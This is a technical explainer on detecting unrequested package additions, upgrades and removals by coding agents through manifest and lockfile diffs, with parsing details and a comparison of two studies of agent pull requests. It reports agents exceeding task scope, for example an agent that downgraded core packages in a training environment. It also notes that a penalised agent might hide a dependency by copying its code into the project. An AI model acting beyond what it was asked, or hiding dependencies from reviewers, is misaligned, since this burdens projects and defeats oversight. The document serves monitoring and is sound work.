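# Detecting unrequested package additions from manifest and lockfile changes

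## Packages, manifests, lockfiles and the question of what was requested

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project to complete a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. An agent sometimes installs a third-party package that nobody requested, or upgrades or removes one the project already used. These changes usually appear in two files, the manifest and the lockfile, and a program can detect them by comparing the files before and after the agent's work. Reviewers can use the comparison to decide what to examine more closely, and developers can use it to label an agent's past work for training. An unrequested addition is a new package that the project itself declares, but that the task neither needed nor asked for, explicitly or by clear implication. Most of the difficulty is in judging what the task asked for or needed, because the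 files don't record that.

### What the two files contain

A package is a unit of code that someone publishes for others to reuse. It may be a large numerical library or a single function. Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, cites escape-string-regexp, an eight-line JavaScript package that almost a thousand other packages directly relied on. A program called a package manager downloads packages from a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or crates.io for Rust. (JavaScript's usual package manager is also called npm.) Programmers call a package a dependency of any project that uses its code. A project declares its direct dependencies itself, while its transitive dependencies are included because other packages need them.

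Developers declare the direct dependencies in the manifest. For each one, as Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, explain, a developer can name an exact version, allow a range of versions, or leave the version open. One of their examples is Modelina, a JavaScript library that generates data models. Its manifest is a file named package.json, and with the other dependencies left out it contains these lines:

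```
"name": "@asyncapi/modelina",
"version": "3.8.0",
"dependencies": {
  "@apidevtools/json-schema-ref-parser": "^11.1.0"
}
```

The caret before 11.1.0 makes this a version range, so npm may install 11.1.0 or any later release below 12.0.0. By convention, developers increase the first number when a release contains changes that can break existing code. *Item 25*, a chapter of a guide to the Rust language, advises against exact versions in a manifest. A project that pins an exact version misses newer releases, including some with security fixes. Pinning also makes it harder to find a version that suits every other package relying on the same dependency.

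Finding such versions is the job of the resolver, the part of a package manager that picks exact versions to satisfy all the declared ranges at once. Its choice depends on what the registry holds that day. Rust's *Cargo.toml vs Cargo.lock*, a documentation page, describes the consequence: one person builds a project today, a colleague builds the same project tomorrow, and the two end up with different code. To prevent this, the package manager writes the versions it chose into a lockfile, and later installations reuse them. Modelina's lockfile has this entry for the package above:

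```
"node_modules/@apidevtools/json-schema-ref-parser": {
  "version": "11.1.1",
  "integrity": "sha512-WZyqzPLrWctQ...",
  "dependencies": { "@jsdevtools/ono": "^7.1.3" }
}
```

The resolver selected 11.1.1, slightly newer than the minimum. The integrity line is a fingerprint of the downloaded archive that lets npm detect a substitution. The full entry also includes the archive's download address. The last line names a transitive dependency, @jsdevtools/ono, and the version range the resolver must satisfy for it.

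Other package managers have similar pairs of files (Cargo.toml and Cargo.lock for Rust, pyproject.toml and poetry.lock for Python projects that use Poetry), though lockfile formats differ considerably and Go's go.mod serves as both manifest and lockfile. For detection, the most important difference between the two files is who writes them. Developers maintain the manifest, by hand or through a command, while the package manager generates the lockfile, which nobody is supposed to edit. A new line in a manifest's dependency list therefore usually reflects a decision by a person or an agent, while hundreds of lockfile lines can change without any such decision. npm's reference page for *package-lock.json* lists readable diffs among the file's purposes, but poor readability was one of the difficulties that came up when Gamage and colleagues interviewed 15 developers.

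### Why a new package matters when every test passes

Cox describes adding a package as handing the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining code to someone on the internet whom the developer often does not know. Cox measures the risk as an expected cost, which is the sum of each bad outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. So the same package can have an expected cost near zero in a hobby project, where failures do little harm, and a high one in a service that a company must run for years.

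Developers also have to trust packages that their manifest doesn't list. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* counts 20 direct dependencies and 161 indirect ones in one project, whose developer has to trust all of them equally because a flaw in any of them is a flaw in the finished program. In 2016 the developer of left-pad, a package with a single eight-line function, deleted it from npm and broke the builds of most Node.js users, many of whom had never heard of it. In November 2018 developers found malicious code in the latest version of event-stream, a package for handling streams of data. The code had been there for two and a half months and harvested large Bitcoin wallets from users of one mobile app. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* recounts how Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed in March 2024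 that the remote-login program on a Linux machine was using too much processor time. He traced the problem to a backdoor in the newest version of liblzma, a compression library. A project's own tests would not have caught the event-stream or liblzma attack, because both packages still worked as advertised.

npm used to automatically run scripts that came with a package during installation, so some of the exposure began then. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12, released in July 2026, runs such scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. This reduces the exposure on machines with the new version, but the package's ordinary code still runs whenever the project calls it.

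Most unnecessary packages are not malicious, but someone still has to follow their security notices, upgrade them and repair whatever an upgrade breaks. Google engineers, in a book hosted by Abseil, advise preferring problems with code under one's own control to problems with outside dependencies, other things being equal. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests miss this maintenance work almost by design. One of its example tasks is to repair date parsing in a project that already has a suitable date library. An agent that installs another date package can make every test pass and still leave the project worse off.

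Adding a package can still be the right choice. Mature packages often contain code that took expertise to write. In another of Singla and colleagues' example tasks, verifying a cryptographic signature, the right answer is to use an established cryptography library rather than write the check by hand. A package's benefits may well outweigh its drawbacks, but when a package is unrequested, nobody on the project has chosen to accept those drawbacks.

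The same reasoning covers upgrades and removals. An upgrade replaces outside code with different outside code, and both event-stream's malicious code and liblzma's backdoor reached people through new versions of packages they already used. Not upgrading is also risky. A fix for a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts came out in March 2017, and in May attackers used that flaw to enter the network of the credit bureau Equifax, which had left some of its servers unpatched. An unrequested upgrade, like an unrequested addition, may therefore benefit a project. Downgrades can do lasting harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent, and only 11 involved hard-to-reverse damage to a system. In one of those, the agent had downgraded core packages in a model-training environment. Removing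 a package can break a feature that no test exercises. Singla and colleagues sensibly count additions, removals and version updates alike as dependency decisions.

### What changed, what caused it, and whether the task called for it

Suppose an agent receives the date-parsing task and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. The pull request adds one line to the manifest and thirty entries to the lockfile. The base is the project before the change, and the head is the project after it. A reviewer might ask which packages differ between base and head, whether the agent's edit caused those differences, and whether the task called for them. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

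Comparing the files produces a dependency diff, a list of packages added, removed or changed in version. Two people who apply the same rules to the same files will get the same list.

Determining why a lockfile changed takes more work, because lockfiles also change for reasons unrelated to any decision about dependencies (lockfile churn). For example, when npm installs from a lockfile created by version 6 or earlier, it automatically rewrites the file to fill in missing information. An agent that installed the project's existing packages only to run the tests could therefore produce a large lockfile change without having chosen any new packages. Rebuilding the lockfile under controlled conditions and comparing the results can often distinguish churn from deliberate dependency changes, but this requires running the package manager rather than only reading the diff.

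A manifest and lockfile don't show whether the task called for a change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes the environment or reads something sensitive. A dependency diff is good evidence that the environment changed, but the reader has to work out what was authorised from the request and its context, and users rarely list what is off-limits. The wording of the request also makes a large difference to how agents behave. The paper compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they explicitly stated the permitted scope, and Claude Code's rate of overeager actions was 17.1% without the statement and zero with it.

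People who try to reconstruct what was requested do not always agree. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave a language model a rubric for judging whether agents had gone beyond their instructions. The rubric lists dependency upgrades among unrequested side effects and tests whether an action was strictly necessary, whether it would surprise a reasonable user, and whether it crossed a stated limit or only an implicit one. Lim and Neo also compared a model's verdicts with a human annotator's on a narrower question, whether an agent had edited files when the user was only asking questions. The two agreed in 7 cases of 10. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the written rubric counted as edits and the annotator did not. Ten cases are very few, but these disagreements were about which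 edits should count, since nobody disputed which files the agent had edited.

The files give a little evidence about whether the task called for a new package. Somebody probably wanted the package if its name appears in the request, and the task probably did not need it if no source file uses it. In most other cases there is little to go on. Singla and colleagues had 117,062 dependency changes from real pull requests but could not tell from the dataset whether an added package had been necessary.

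### A cheap sign of staying within the task

This trace matters particularly to people who train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests, and an agent can pass them all while doing many things nobody wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, judges training signals by whether they are cheap enough to produce at scale, how much of the user's intent they reflect, and whether they stay reliable once a model is optimising against them. Tests are cheap and fairly reliable under optimisation, but they reflect only a small part of the user's intent. Expert human review reflects far more of it but is too expensive to use on every attempt.

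Automating the judgement also takes a lot of work. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much of what agents write is needed by splitting each change into blocks, undoing the blocks one at a time and rerunning the task's tests after each. For 6,728 successful changes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repair tasks, that meant grading 30,265 blocks. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change proved unneeded. The result depended heavily on the check. With the tests alone, 33% of human developers' own code blocks counted as unneeded, but the figure fell to 3% once Goel and colleagues also probed how the program behaved. Counting lines would have been easier but misleading, because although the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

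User complaints are another possible source. Tang and colleagues found that the agent went beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of their episodes, for example by adding infrastructure that nobody requested. They used one language-model pass to extract candidate episodes and a second to check them, and the second pass discarded nearly half. This method also finds only problems that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation, and developers can easily miss a stray package.

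A dependency diff avoids much of this work because it needs no human reader and, for the bare list of changes, no test runs. A new direct dependency is also more informative than a new line of code, because each one is a separate commitment that the project did not have before. If the task plainly gave no reason to add one, the addition is decent evidence that the agent strayed. A trainer can then use the diff in place of the more laborious judgement of whether the agent stayed within the task.

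Training already uses similar mechanical checks. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a small model that merges a proposed edit into a file. Its reward penalises altered lines outside the region that should change more heavily (a weight of 0.35) than wrong lines inside it (0.25). This works because the correct final file is known in advance, which is seldom true of a whole software task. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for agents, in which rules about behaviour, such as a penalty for repeated calls to the same tool, supplement a main score for completing the task. A rule about unexplained packages would fit well among these.

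Such a rule could also train the wrong behavior. In *CROCODIL* (2026), a code-editing model trained with a similarity penalty in its reward stopped adding unrelated helper functions, as intended, but became more likely to leave out requested edits that seemed minor. An agent penalized for every new package might likewise write its own cryptography, or copy a package's source code into the project, where neither the manifest nor the lockfile would show it. Most of an agent's work doesn't change the list of dependencies anyway; *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found a new library in only 1.3% of the pull requests it examined.

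## How a list of changed packages is extracted from two versions of a project

A program produces a dependency diff by reading the manifests and lockfiles in the base and head versions of a project, then comparing the packages it finds in each. Nesbitt (2026), in *git pkgs explore your dependency history*, writes that nobody reads raw lockfile diffs, which can run to thousands of lines per commit and which GitHub hides by default in pull requests. The comparison takes a few lines of code. Most errors come from the earlier steps of selecting the versions to compare, selecting the files to read and parsing their contents.

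### Choosing the versions and finding the files

An agent usually works on its own branch, a separate line of changes, while other people keep adding to the main branch. The agent's version should be compared with the latest commit (saved version) that both branches share, which the version-control program Git calls their merge base. Pull requests on GitHub use this comparison, according to GitHub's *Branches*. Git can also compare the agent's branch with the current main branch, but once other people have changed the main branch, that comparison attributes their changes to the agent. If a colleague adds package-x to the main branch an hour after the agent starts, the comparison shows the agent removing package-x, because the agent's branch never had it.

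Two branches can have several merge bases if people have merged each into the other. Git's merge-base command then prints only one of them, and the manual doesn't specify which. To account for this, a program can use the --all option to get every merge base, list the changed packages relative to each, and flag the pull request if the lists differ. A training run may have no pull request, in which case the base is the folder as it was when the agent started, including any uncommitted edits by the user.

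Next, the program lists every manifest and lockfile in both versions, because an agent can create a manifest for a new sub-project or delete an existing one. It can identify these files by name alone. git-pkgs' *manifests* (2026), an open-source parsing library, recognises files from more than 40 ecosystems, each made up of a registry and its package managers and file formats. However, package managers may no longer use some of the files a program recognises. For example, npm stopped reading npm-shrinkwrap.json, an older kind of lockfile, in version 12, so changes to that file no longer affect what npm installs.

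Many repositories contain several sub-projects. With npm workspaces, each sub-project has its own package.json, but only the root has a package-lock.json. FOSSA's *Npm Lockfile*, documentation for a commercial scanner, describes combining all the manifests to work out which locked packages are direct dependencies. A program that read only the root manifest would mistake the sub-projects' direct dependencies for transitive ones.

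The program also has to skip some folders, such as node_modules, which holds the downloaded packages. Each of these has its own package.json, and counting those files would make the project's own declarations hard to find. *WEAVE* (2026), a pipeline that builds tasks for coding agents from real pull requests, excludes node_modules and vendor folders for a similar reason. But it is easy to skip too much. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) ran three programs that inventory a project's packages on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, and checked the results against the lockfiles. One of the programs, cdxgen, silently ignored any lockfile in a folder named exactly "examples". That rule and a few like it explained every package that cdxgen missed in the Rust projects when all their lockfiles were available.

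### Reading each file into records

The program turns every entry in these files into a record with the same six fields:

```
(ecosystem, name, version, source, group, file)
```

The Modelina entries shown earlier become two records. The one from package.json has the range ^11.1.0 as its version, and the one from package-lock.json has the exact version 11.1.1. Each record's source is usually the registry, but it can be a git repository, a web address or a local folder. The group is the use the project declares for the package. In package.json, `dependencies` lists what the software needs when it runs, `devDependencies` lists what developers need for testing and building, and `peerDependencies` lists what the project expects its own users to supply.

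A parser has to handle the peculiarities of each lockfile format. Lockfiles from npm 7 and 8 list the packages twice, once under `packages` and again under `dependencies` for older versions of npm. npm ignores the second list when the first is present, and a parser should do the same. Sub-projects can appear as links without a version, and Syft, another program that Prado and colleagues tested, reported these as extra packages of unknown version. pnpm sometimes attaches another package's name and version to a version number, as in `11.1.16_graphql@16.14.2`, where the actual version is 11.1.16. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) notes that Ruby's lockfiles can attach the processor and operating system instead. A program that keeps these suffixes can report an upgrade when only the suffix has changed.

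It is safer to keep every package record at this stage and filter by group afterwards. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that the packages agents add are mostly for testing and developer tooling, so discarding development packages could hide many of these additions. In one npm project, Prado and colleagues found that Syft reported all 2,249 runtime packages and none of the 4,930 development packages, which may suit an inventory of software in production but not a search for added packages. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) describes a similar gap in lockfiles from the Python tool Pipenv, where Syft and another program, Trivy, read the "default" group and skipped "develop". Trivy's filter also had a fault in JavaScript projects that dropped a development package but kept one of that package's dependencies, which then looked like a direct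 dependency of the project.

The program also needs to handle files it cannot read separately. If a syntax error in the head's package.json produced an empty list, every package in the project would seem to have been removed. A small scanner documented on pkg.go.dev handles this sensibly by returning the manifests it could parse and an error for each one it could not. When an agent creates the project's first lockfile, every package in it would seem to have been added, though perhaps none is new to the project. In that case, the program should rely on the manifests alone.

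Before comparing names, the program has to normalise them, because some registries accept several spellings of one name. For Python, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* gives the rule as one line of code:

```
re.sub(r"[-_.]+", "-", name).lower()
```

Name normalization for Python packages replaces each run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with a single hyphen and puts the name in lower case, so Package_A and package.a both become package-a. Other registries have their own rules. *Go modules for package management tooling* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends writing the result as a package URL, a standard identifier that includes the ecosystem, such as `pkg:npm/lodash`. This distinguishes a package called requests on PyPI from an unrelated one of the same name on npm.

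Aliases are harder to handle because npm lets a project install one package under another's name. In one project that Prado and colleagues examined, the name react-dom pointed to a different package, @hot-loader/react-dom. Two of the three programs reported the alias, and the third reported the real name. To detect what an agent changed, a program should compare real names and keep the alias as a note. Otherwise, an agent could replace the code behind a familiar name without any new package appearing in the list.

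### Comparing the records

Let p stand for a package, meaning an ecosystem plus a normalised name. D(p) is the set of places that declare p, where a place is a manifest and a group within it. V(p) is the set of exact versions that the lockfiles list for p, and S(p) is the set of its sources. The subscripts b and h mark base and head, ∅ is the empty set, and A \ B contains whatever is in A but not in B. The classes of change are then:

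```
declared_b = { p : D_b(p) ≠ ∅ }
declared_h = { p : D_h(p) ≠ ∅ }

added           = declared_h \ declared_b
removed         = declared_b \ declared_h
moved           = { p : D_b(p) \ D_h(p) ≠ ∅ and D_h(p) \ D_b(p) ≠ ∅ }
upgraded        = { p : V_b(p) = {v}, V_h(p) = {w}, w later than v }
downgraded      = { p : V_b(p) = {v}, V_h(p) = {w}, w earlier than v }
source switched = { p : S_b(p) ≠ ∅, S_h(p) ≠ ∅, S_b(p) ≠ S_h(p) }
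```

And the whole procedure is short:

```
function records(version):
    R = empty set
    for file in find_manifests_and_lockfiles(version):
        for r in parse(file):              # report any file that fails
            r.name = normalise(r.ecosystem, r.name)
            add r to R
    return R

base = merge_base(main_branch, agent_branch)
B = records(base)
H = records(agent_branch)
for p in packages(B) ∪ packages(H):
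    report every class that p belongs to
```

A package can belong to several classes at once, for example if an agent moves it to another group and upgrades it.

The lines for added and removed packages use only the manifests, so they cover direct dependencies. With V in place of D, the same lines list every package that entered or left the lockfiles, and any of these that no manifest declares are transitive. It helps to report the two lists separately because lockfile changes can far outnumber manifest changes. Sample output in the documentation of git-pkgs (2026), a tool built on the parsing library above, shows 294 manifest changes and 4,269 lockfile changes in one Ruby application's history. The lists can also differ when an agent declares a package that was already present as a transitive dependency, since the project gains a direct dependency but the lockfile gains no package.

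In a repository with several sub-projects, D(p) can gain a place without losing one when a sub-project starts to use a package that another already declared. No new outside code enters the repository, but the sub-project has a new direct dependency, so the program should report it as an addition to that sub-project. Liu, Bogdan and Baudry (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects*, also distinguish moves between groups from relocations, in which a package moves from one sub-project's package.json to another's in the same commit but stays in the same group.

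Identifying upgrades and downgrades requires exact versions, which a manifest often lacks. *Bridge* (2026), a system that collects examples of library updates from Java projects, leaves out version ranges for this reason. Editing a range may not change the installed version. According to npm's documentation, if a developer changes ^7.0.0 to ^7.1.0 and the locked version already satisfies the new range, npm updates only the lockfile's metadata. The program also has to compare versions number by number. One pull request in *Update from Hell* (2026), a benchmark of upgrades that break existing code, takes the glob package from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. This upgrade would look like a downgrade if the versions were compared as text, because 10.3.3 sorts before 8.1.0. Sometimes npm installs two versions of the same package. V(p) then has two members, and the program should list the versions gained and lost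 without guessing which replaced which.

The program should record only the registry, repository or folder as a package's source, because npm's full download address contains the version and changes with every upgrade. Prado and colleagues describe a project that used a copy of a package from someone's GitHub repository, with the ordinary version number 0.1.3. A program that compared only version numbers would miss a switch from the registry's 0.1.3 to that copy. Since version 12, npm has refused packages from git repositories unless the user allows them, so such a switch may come with a change to the project's npm settings. Comparing integrity fingerprints is also useful when a package's version and source are both unchanged. A different fingerprint means that the same version now has different contents, which git-pkgs treats as a possible sign of a supply chain attack.

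Comparing two versions of a project doesn't show whether an added package had been used and removed before, so finding this out requires a search of older commits. Of the 33,087 JavaScript projects that Liu and colleagues studied, 79.1% had removed a package or moved one to another group, and 33.1% of those later reintroduced a package they had removed. An addition may therefore reverse someone's earlier decision to drop the package, which a reviewer would probably want to know.

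### Why changed lines are not enough

A cheaper method is to search the changed lines of a manifest for text that looks like a package and a version. Both *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and Singla and colleagues did this with patterns written for each format, and their counts of agents' additions differ considerably. The method is reasonable when a dataset contains only diffs, since a fragment of a JSON file is not valid JSON and an ordinary parser will reject it. But a fragment often omits the information that matters most. Git shows three unchanged lines on either side of a change by default, so in a long manifest a reader might see only this:

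```
@@ -41,6 +41,7 @@
     "package-f": "^1.0.0",
     "package-g": "^3.2.0",
     "package-h": "^0.9.1",
+    "package-x": "^4.0.0",
     "package-i": "^2.2.0",
     "package-j": "^5.1.0",
     "package-k": "^1.4.2",
```

The name of the block is somewhere above line 41. It could be `dependencies`, `devDependencies`, `peerDependencies` or `overrides`, which forces a particular version of a package without declaring it as a dependency. Other lines in a package.json have the same form but don't name a package, such as the project's own version (`"version": "3.8.0"`) and the version of Node.js it requires (`"node": ">=18"`). Parsing the file identifies the block each entry belongs to, so nobody has to anticipate these cases when writing a pattern.

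Moving an entry causes a different error. Here a developer has moved package-m from the runtime group to the development group:

```
   "dependencies": {
-    "package-m": "^1.3.0",
     "package-n": "^2.0.0"
   },
   "devDependencies": {
+    "package-m": "^1.3.0",
     "package-o": "^5.0.0"
   }
```

A line-by-line comparison shows a package moved between groups as one removal and one addition. Sorting a list alphabetically can look the same without changing any dependency. A program could cancel out identical lines, but it would then miss the move. A package's line may also change when it moves. Liu and colleagues describe a commit to the JavaScript library vue-axios that moved axios from `dependencies` to `peerDependencies` and changed its version range from ^0.20.0 to >= 0.20.0. The same commit moved the build tool gulp-file to the development group and removed another, rollup-babel.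 Liu and colleagues' program parses each version of package.json in full and compares the groups, so it finds one removal and two moves. Among the projects in their study that had removed or moved any package, 38.0% had moved at least one between groups.

*Bridge* and *WEAVE* also use parsers for dependency files. Anyone who has the repository can parse the files from any commit, because Git stores every committed version in full. Parsing is limited when a manifest is a program, such as Python's setup.py, because the list of packages may depend on what happens when it runs. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to check the text diff as well, since some dependencies cannot be parsed and will be missing from the list.

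### A worked example

A small JavaScript project has a failing test. Its date parser should accept dates with a time-zone offset, and it rejects them. The user asks an agent to fix the test and says nothing about packages. The project already uses package-a, a date library that can parse such dates, and package-t, which runs the tests. The agent installs a second date library with `npm install package-b`, calls it from the parser, and the test passes. The manifest changes as follows:

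```
--- a/package.json
+++ b/package.json
@@ -2,7 +2,8 @@
   "name": "small-project",
   "version": "1.0.0",
   "dependencies": {
-    "package-a": "^2.1.0"
+    "package-a": "^2.1.0",
+    "package-b": "^4.0.0"
   },
   "devDependencies": {
     "package-t": "^5.0.0"
```

The lockfile changes too. This extract leaves out download addresses, fingerprints and the opening entry, which repeats the manifest's lists:

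```
     "node_modules/package-a": {
       "version": "2.3.0"
     },
+    "node_modules/package-b": {
+      "version": "4.0.2",
+      "dependencies": { "package-c": "^1.0.0" }
+    },
+    "node_modules/package-c": {
+      "version": "1.2.0"
+    },
     "node_modules/package-d": {
-      "version": "1.4.2",
+      "version": "1.4.3",
       "dev": true
     },
```

From these files the program produces a dependency diff with three rows:

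| Package | Change | Base | Head | Direct or transitive | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| package-b | added | none | 4.0.2 (declared as ^4.0.0) | direct | runtime |
| package-c | added | none | 1.2.0 | transitive | runtime |
| package-d | upgraded | 1.4.2 | 1.4.3 | transitive | development |

The line for package-a changed only because JSON requires a comma between entries. Its record is the same in base and head, so it isn't in the table. Matching every added line would have listed package-a as a new dependency.

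Package-c is listed because package-b needs it. Package-d is a dependency of the test runner and has nothing to do with dates, and the files don't show why it changed. The table also doesn't show that package-a could have done the job. In Singla and colleagues' Python version of this task, the correct fix calls a function in the dateutil library, which the project already has.

The group column depends on the flags in the agent's install command, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. npm lists a new package under `dependencies` by default and under `devDependencies` if the command includes `--save-dev`. With `--no-save`, npm installs the package without changing the manifest or lockfile.

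### Packages that these files never record

If the agent had used `--no-save`, the dependency diff would have been empty, and the test would still have passed on the agent's machine. Python's `pip install` and commands that install a package for the whole machine also leave the manifest unchanged. The most direct evidence of such an install is the log of commands the agent ran, but the installed files are also evidence. npm keeps a hidden lockfile inside `node_modules` that describes what is installed, and a program can compare it with `package-lock.json`. Projects seldom commit `node_modules`, so this evidence usually disappears with the agent's machine. If the project's code needs a package missing from the manifest, installing the project afresh and running the tests will usually expose the problem.

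Code can also import a transitive package that the manifest doesn't declare. npm normally places most packages in one shared folder, where the project's code can find even undeclared ones. npm's documentation calls such imported packages phantom dependencies, and recommends an installation layout that exposes only declared packages, so that these imports fail during development. A phantom dependency shows up as an import statement with no matching entry in the manifest.

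Runner commands download a package and run it once, for example to generate starting files. npm's version, npx, puts the package in a cache folder outside the project. It asks for confirmation before downloading unless nobody is at the terminal, which is usual when an agent runs commands. The command log records the run, and npm can list what npx has left in the cache. Files the package generated may stay in the project.

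A Dockerfile, the most common kind of container file, describes how to build the environment in which software runs. It names an existing system image to start from and then runs shell commands, any of which may install packages. A program that reads only package.json and its equivalents will miss packages installed this way. git-pkgs treats Dockerfiles as manifests, along with the workflow files that automate tests on GitHub. Install commands in these files appear in the text diff, so a program can search changed container and workflow files for the usual ones.

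A web page can load a library directly from another site with a script tag, an HTML element that contains the script's address. The visitor's browser, not the package manager, downloads the library each time someone opens the page. The addition appears as an outside address in a changed HTML file or template, and the browser's record of network requests shows what it fetched.

Copied source code is the hardest to recognise, because once an agent pastes a library into the project, the library looks much like the project's own code. GitHub offers no dependency view for a committed file such as jquery.js. The text diff shows new files, often large ones, which may contain a licence notice or the library's name. cdxgen searches for file names that combine a name with a version number. It gives each match a confidence of 0.25, against 1.0 for a lockfile entry, and Prado and colleagues found that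 it sometimes produced nonsense such as a package called "for@license". Developers often put copied libraries in a folder called vendor, which programs like *WEAVE* skip. This makes sense when listing declared packages, but a separate check for copied code has to include that folder.

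## How often coding agents add, upgrade and remove packages

Most of the evidence on how often agents change a project's packages comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers mostly use a subset called AIDev-pop, which has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. According to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), these pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025, so they reflect the agents of that time. Five agents wrote them, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 from OpenAI Codex but only 459 from Claude Code.

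Two studies have counted the packages that agents added in AIDev-pop. One total is about eleven times the other.

### The lower count

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang, covers 26,760 of the pull requests, in four languages. Agents wrote at least one new import statement in 29.5% of them. They imported a third-party library in 21.8%, but added a package to the manifest in only 1.3% (345 pull requests). Those 345 contained 2,128 additions, about six each.

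| Language | Pull requests | Importing any library | Adding a package | Packages added | Merged (all) | Merged (adding a package) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 9 (0.1%) | 95 | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 200 (2.8%) | 1,237 | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 16 (0.2%) | 203 | 82.7% | 31.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 120 (6.1%) | 593 | 57.8% | 46.7% |
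| All four | 26,760 | 29.5% | 345 (1.3%) | 2,128 | 72.5% | 57.4% |

Agents gave a version or a version range for 75.0% of the packages they added. Twist and Zhang regard this as good practice and contrast it with earlier research in which only about 9% of library-related exchanges with a language model mentioned a version. Part of the difference is due to file formats. The rate was 100% in TypeScript and Go, where the manifest normally has a version next to every package name. It was 82.5% in Python, where the version is optional, and 46.9% in C#, where a project can keep its versions in a separate central file.

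Maintainers merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added a package, compared with 72.5% of all pull requests. The mix of languages explains little of this gap. If maintainers had merged the 345 package-adding pull requests at each language's usual rate, they would have merged about 240 instead of 198. The drop is largest in Go, but that result is based on only 16 pull requests.

These rates don't reliably show what maintainers thought of the packages. Some of the pull requests create whole projects, and maintainers may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to the packages. Merging isn't good evidence of approval either. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied merged pull requests that changed both a program and the files used to deploy it. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% of those written by agents were merged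 without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

### The higher count, and why the two differ

Singla and colleagues looked at manifests in all of AIDev-pop, across seven ecosystems, and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents. Additions made up 45% of them (roughly 24,000), removals 29.5% (roughly 15,700) and version updates 25.5% (roughly 13,600). These are counts of changes, so the additions could be spread over thousands of pull requests or concentrated in a few hundred.

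Four differences between the studies might explain the gap in additions, and the papers don't settle which of them does.

**Languages.** Pull requests in other languages seem very unlikely to account for the missing 21,800 additions. The four languages cover 80% of AIDev-pop, so the remaining 6,836 pull requests would need more than three additions each, about forty times the average in the four languages. But Twist and Zhang may have missed additions in repositories that use several languages. Their repository counts add up as if each repository had exactly one language. If they searched each one only for that language's manifests, they would have missed the package.json of a website inside a Python or Go project. They also left out Rust because its pull requests relied heavily on packages internal to the repository, which they could not tell from external ones. If Rust were included, such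 packages could easily be counted as third-party additions.

AIDev-pop stores changes commit by commit. If an agent adds a package, removes it and then puts it back, counting by commit gives two additions and one removal, while comparing base and head gives one addition. Other users of the data avoid this. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* combines the changes to each file into one row per pull request, and Soualhi and Suleiman keep only the final state of each file. Neither of the two dependency studies describes such a step. Counting by commit could have inflated both totals, so it helps explain the gap only if the studies handled this differently. It doesn't affect the 1.3%, because each pull request counts once however many commits it has.

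**New projects.** An agent that creates a project from scratch adds all of the project's packages at once. Twist and Zhang's 2,128 additions involve 1,119 different packages, and they attribute much of this variety to a small number of such pull requests. Singla and colleagues' data includes the same pull requests, so these can explain the difference between the two papers' totals only if one paper's program read manifests that the other's skipped. For example, one program may have read the package.json files in committed node_modules folders, which neither paper mentions excluding, but this is a guess.

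**Parsing** is probably the largest cause. Both studies searched changed lines, but in package.json, and usually in go.mod, an entry is marked as a dependency only by the name of its block, which the diff often leaves out. Every ordinary entry in Python's requirements.txt is a dependency, and a C# project file has PackageReference on the same line as the package. Twist and Zhang's results divide in the same way, with 0.1% of pull requests adding a package in TypeScript and 0.2% in Go, against 2.8% in Python and 6.1% in C#. The few TypeScript and Go pull requests that did count added more packages each (10.6 and 12.7, against 6.2 in Python and 4.9 in C#). This would happen if the program mostly recognised packages when the diff showed the whole block, as it does when an agent creates the file.

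Twist and Zhang offer two other explanations, that Go has a strong standard library and that agents often have trouble installing packages. Both may be true, but neither accounts well for TypeScript, where 2,847 pull requests imported a third-party library and 9 added one. Twist and Zhang also checked 100 diffs per language by hand. But if additions are as rare as they found, a sample of that size could easily contain none, and then the check would not reveal that the program was missing them.

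The paper may also overcount additions in Python and C#. It describes extracting packages from added lines, and an upgrade produces an added line too, so some of the counted additions may be upgrades.

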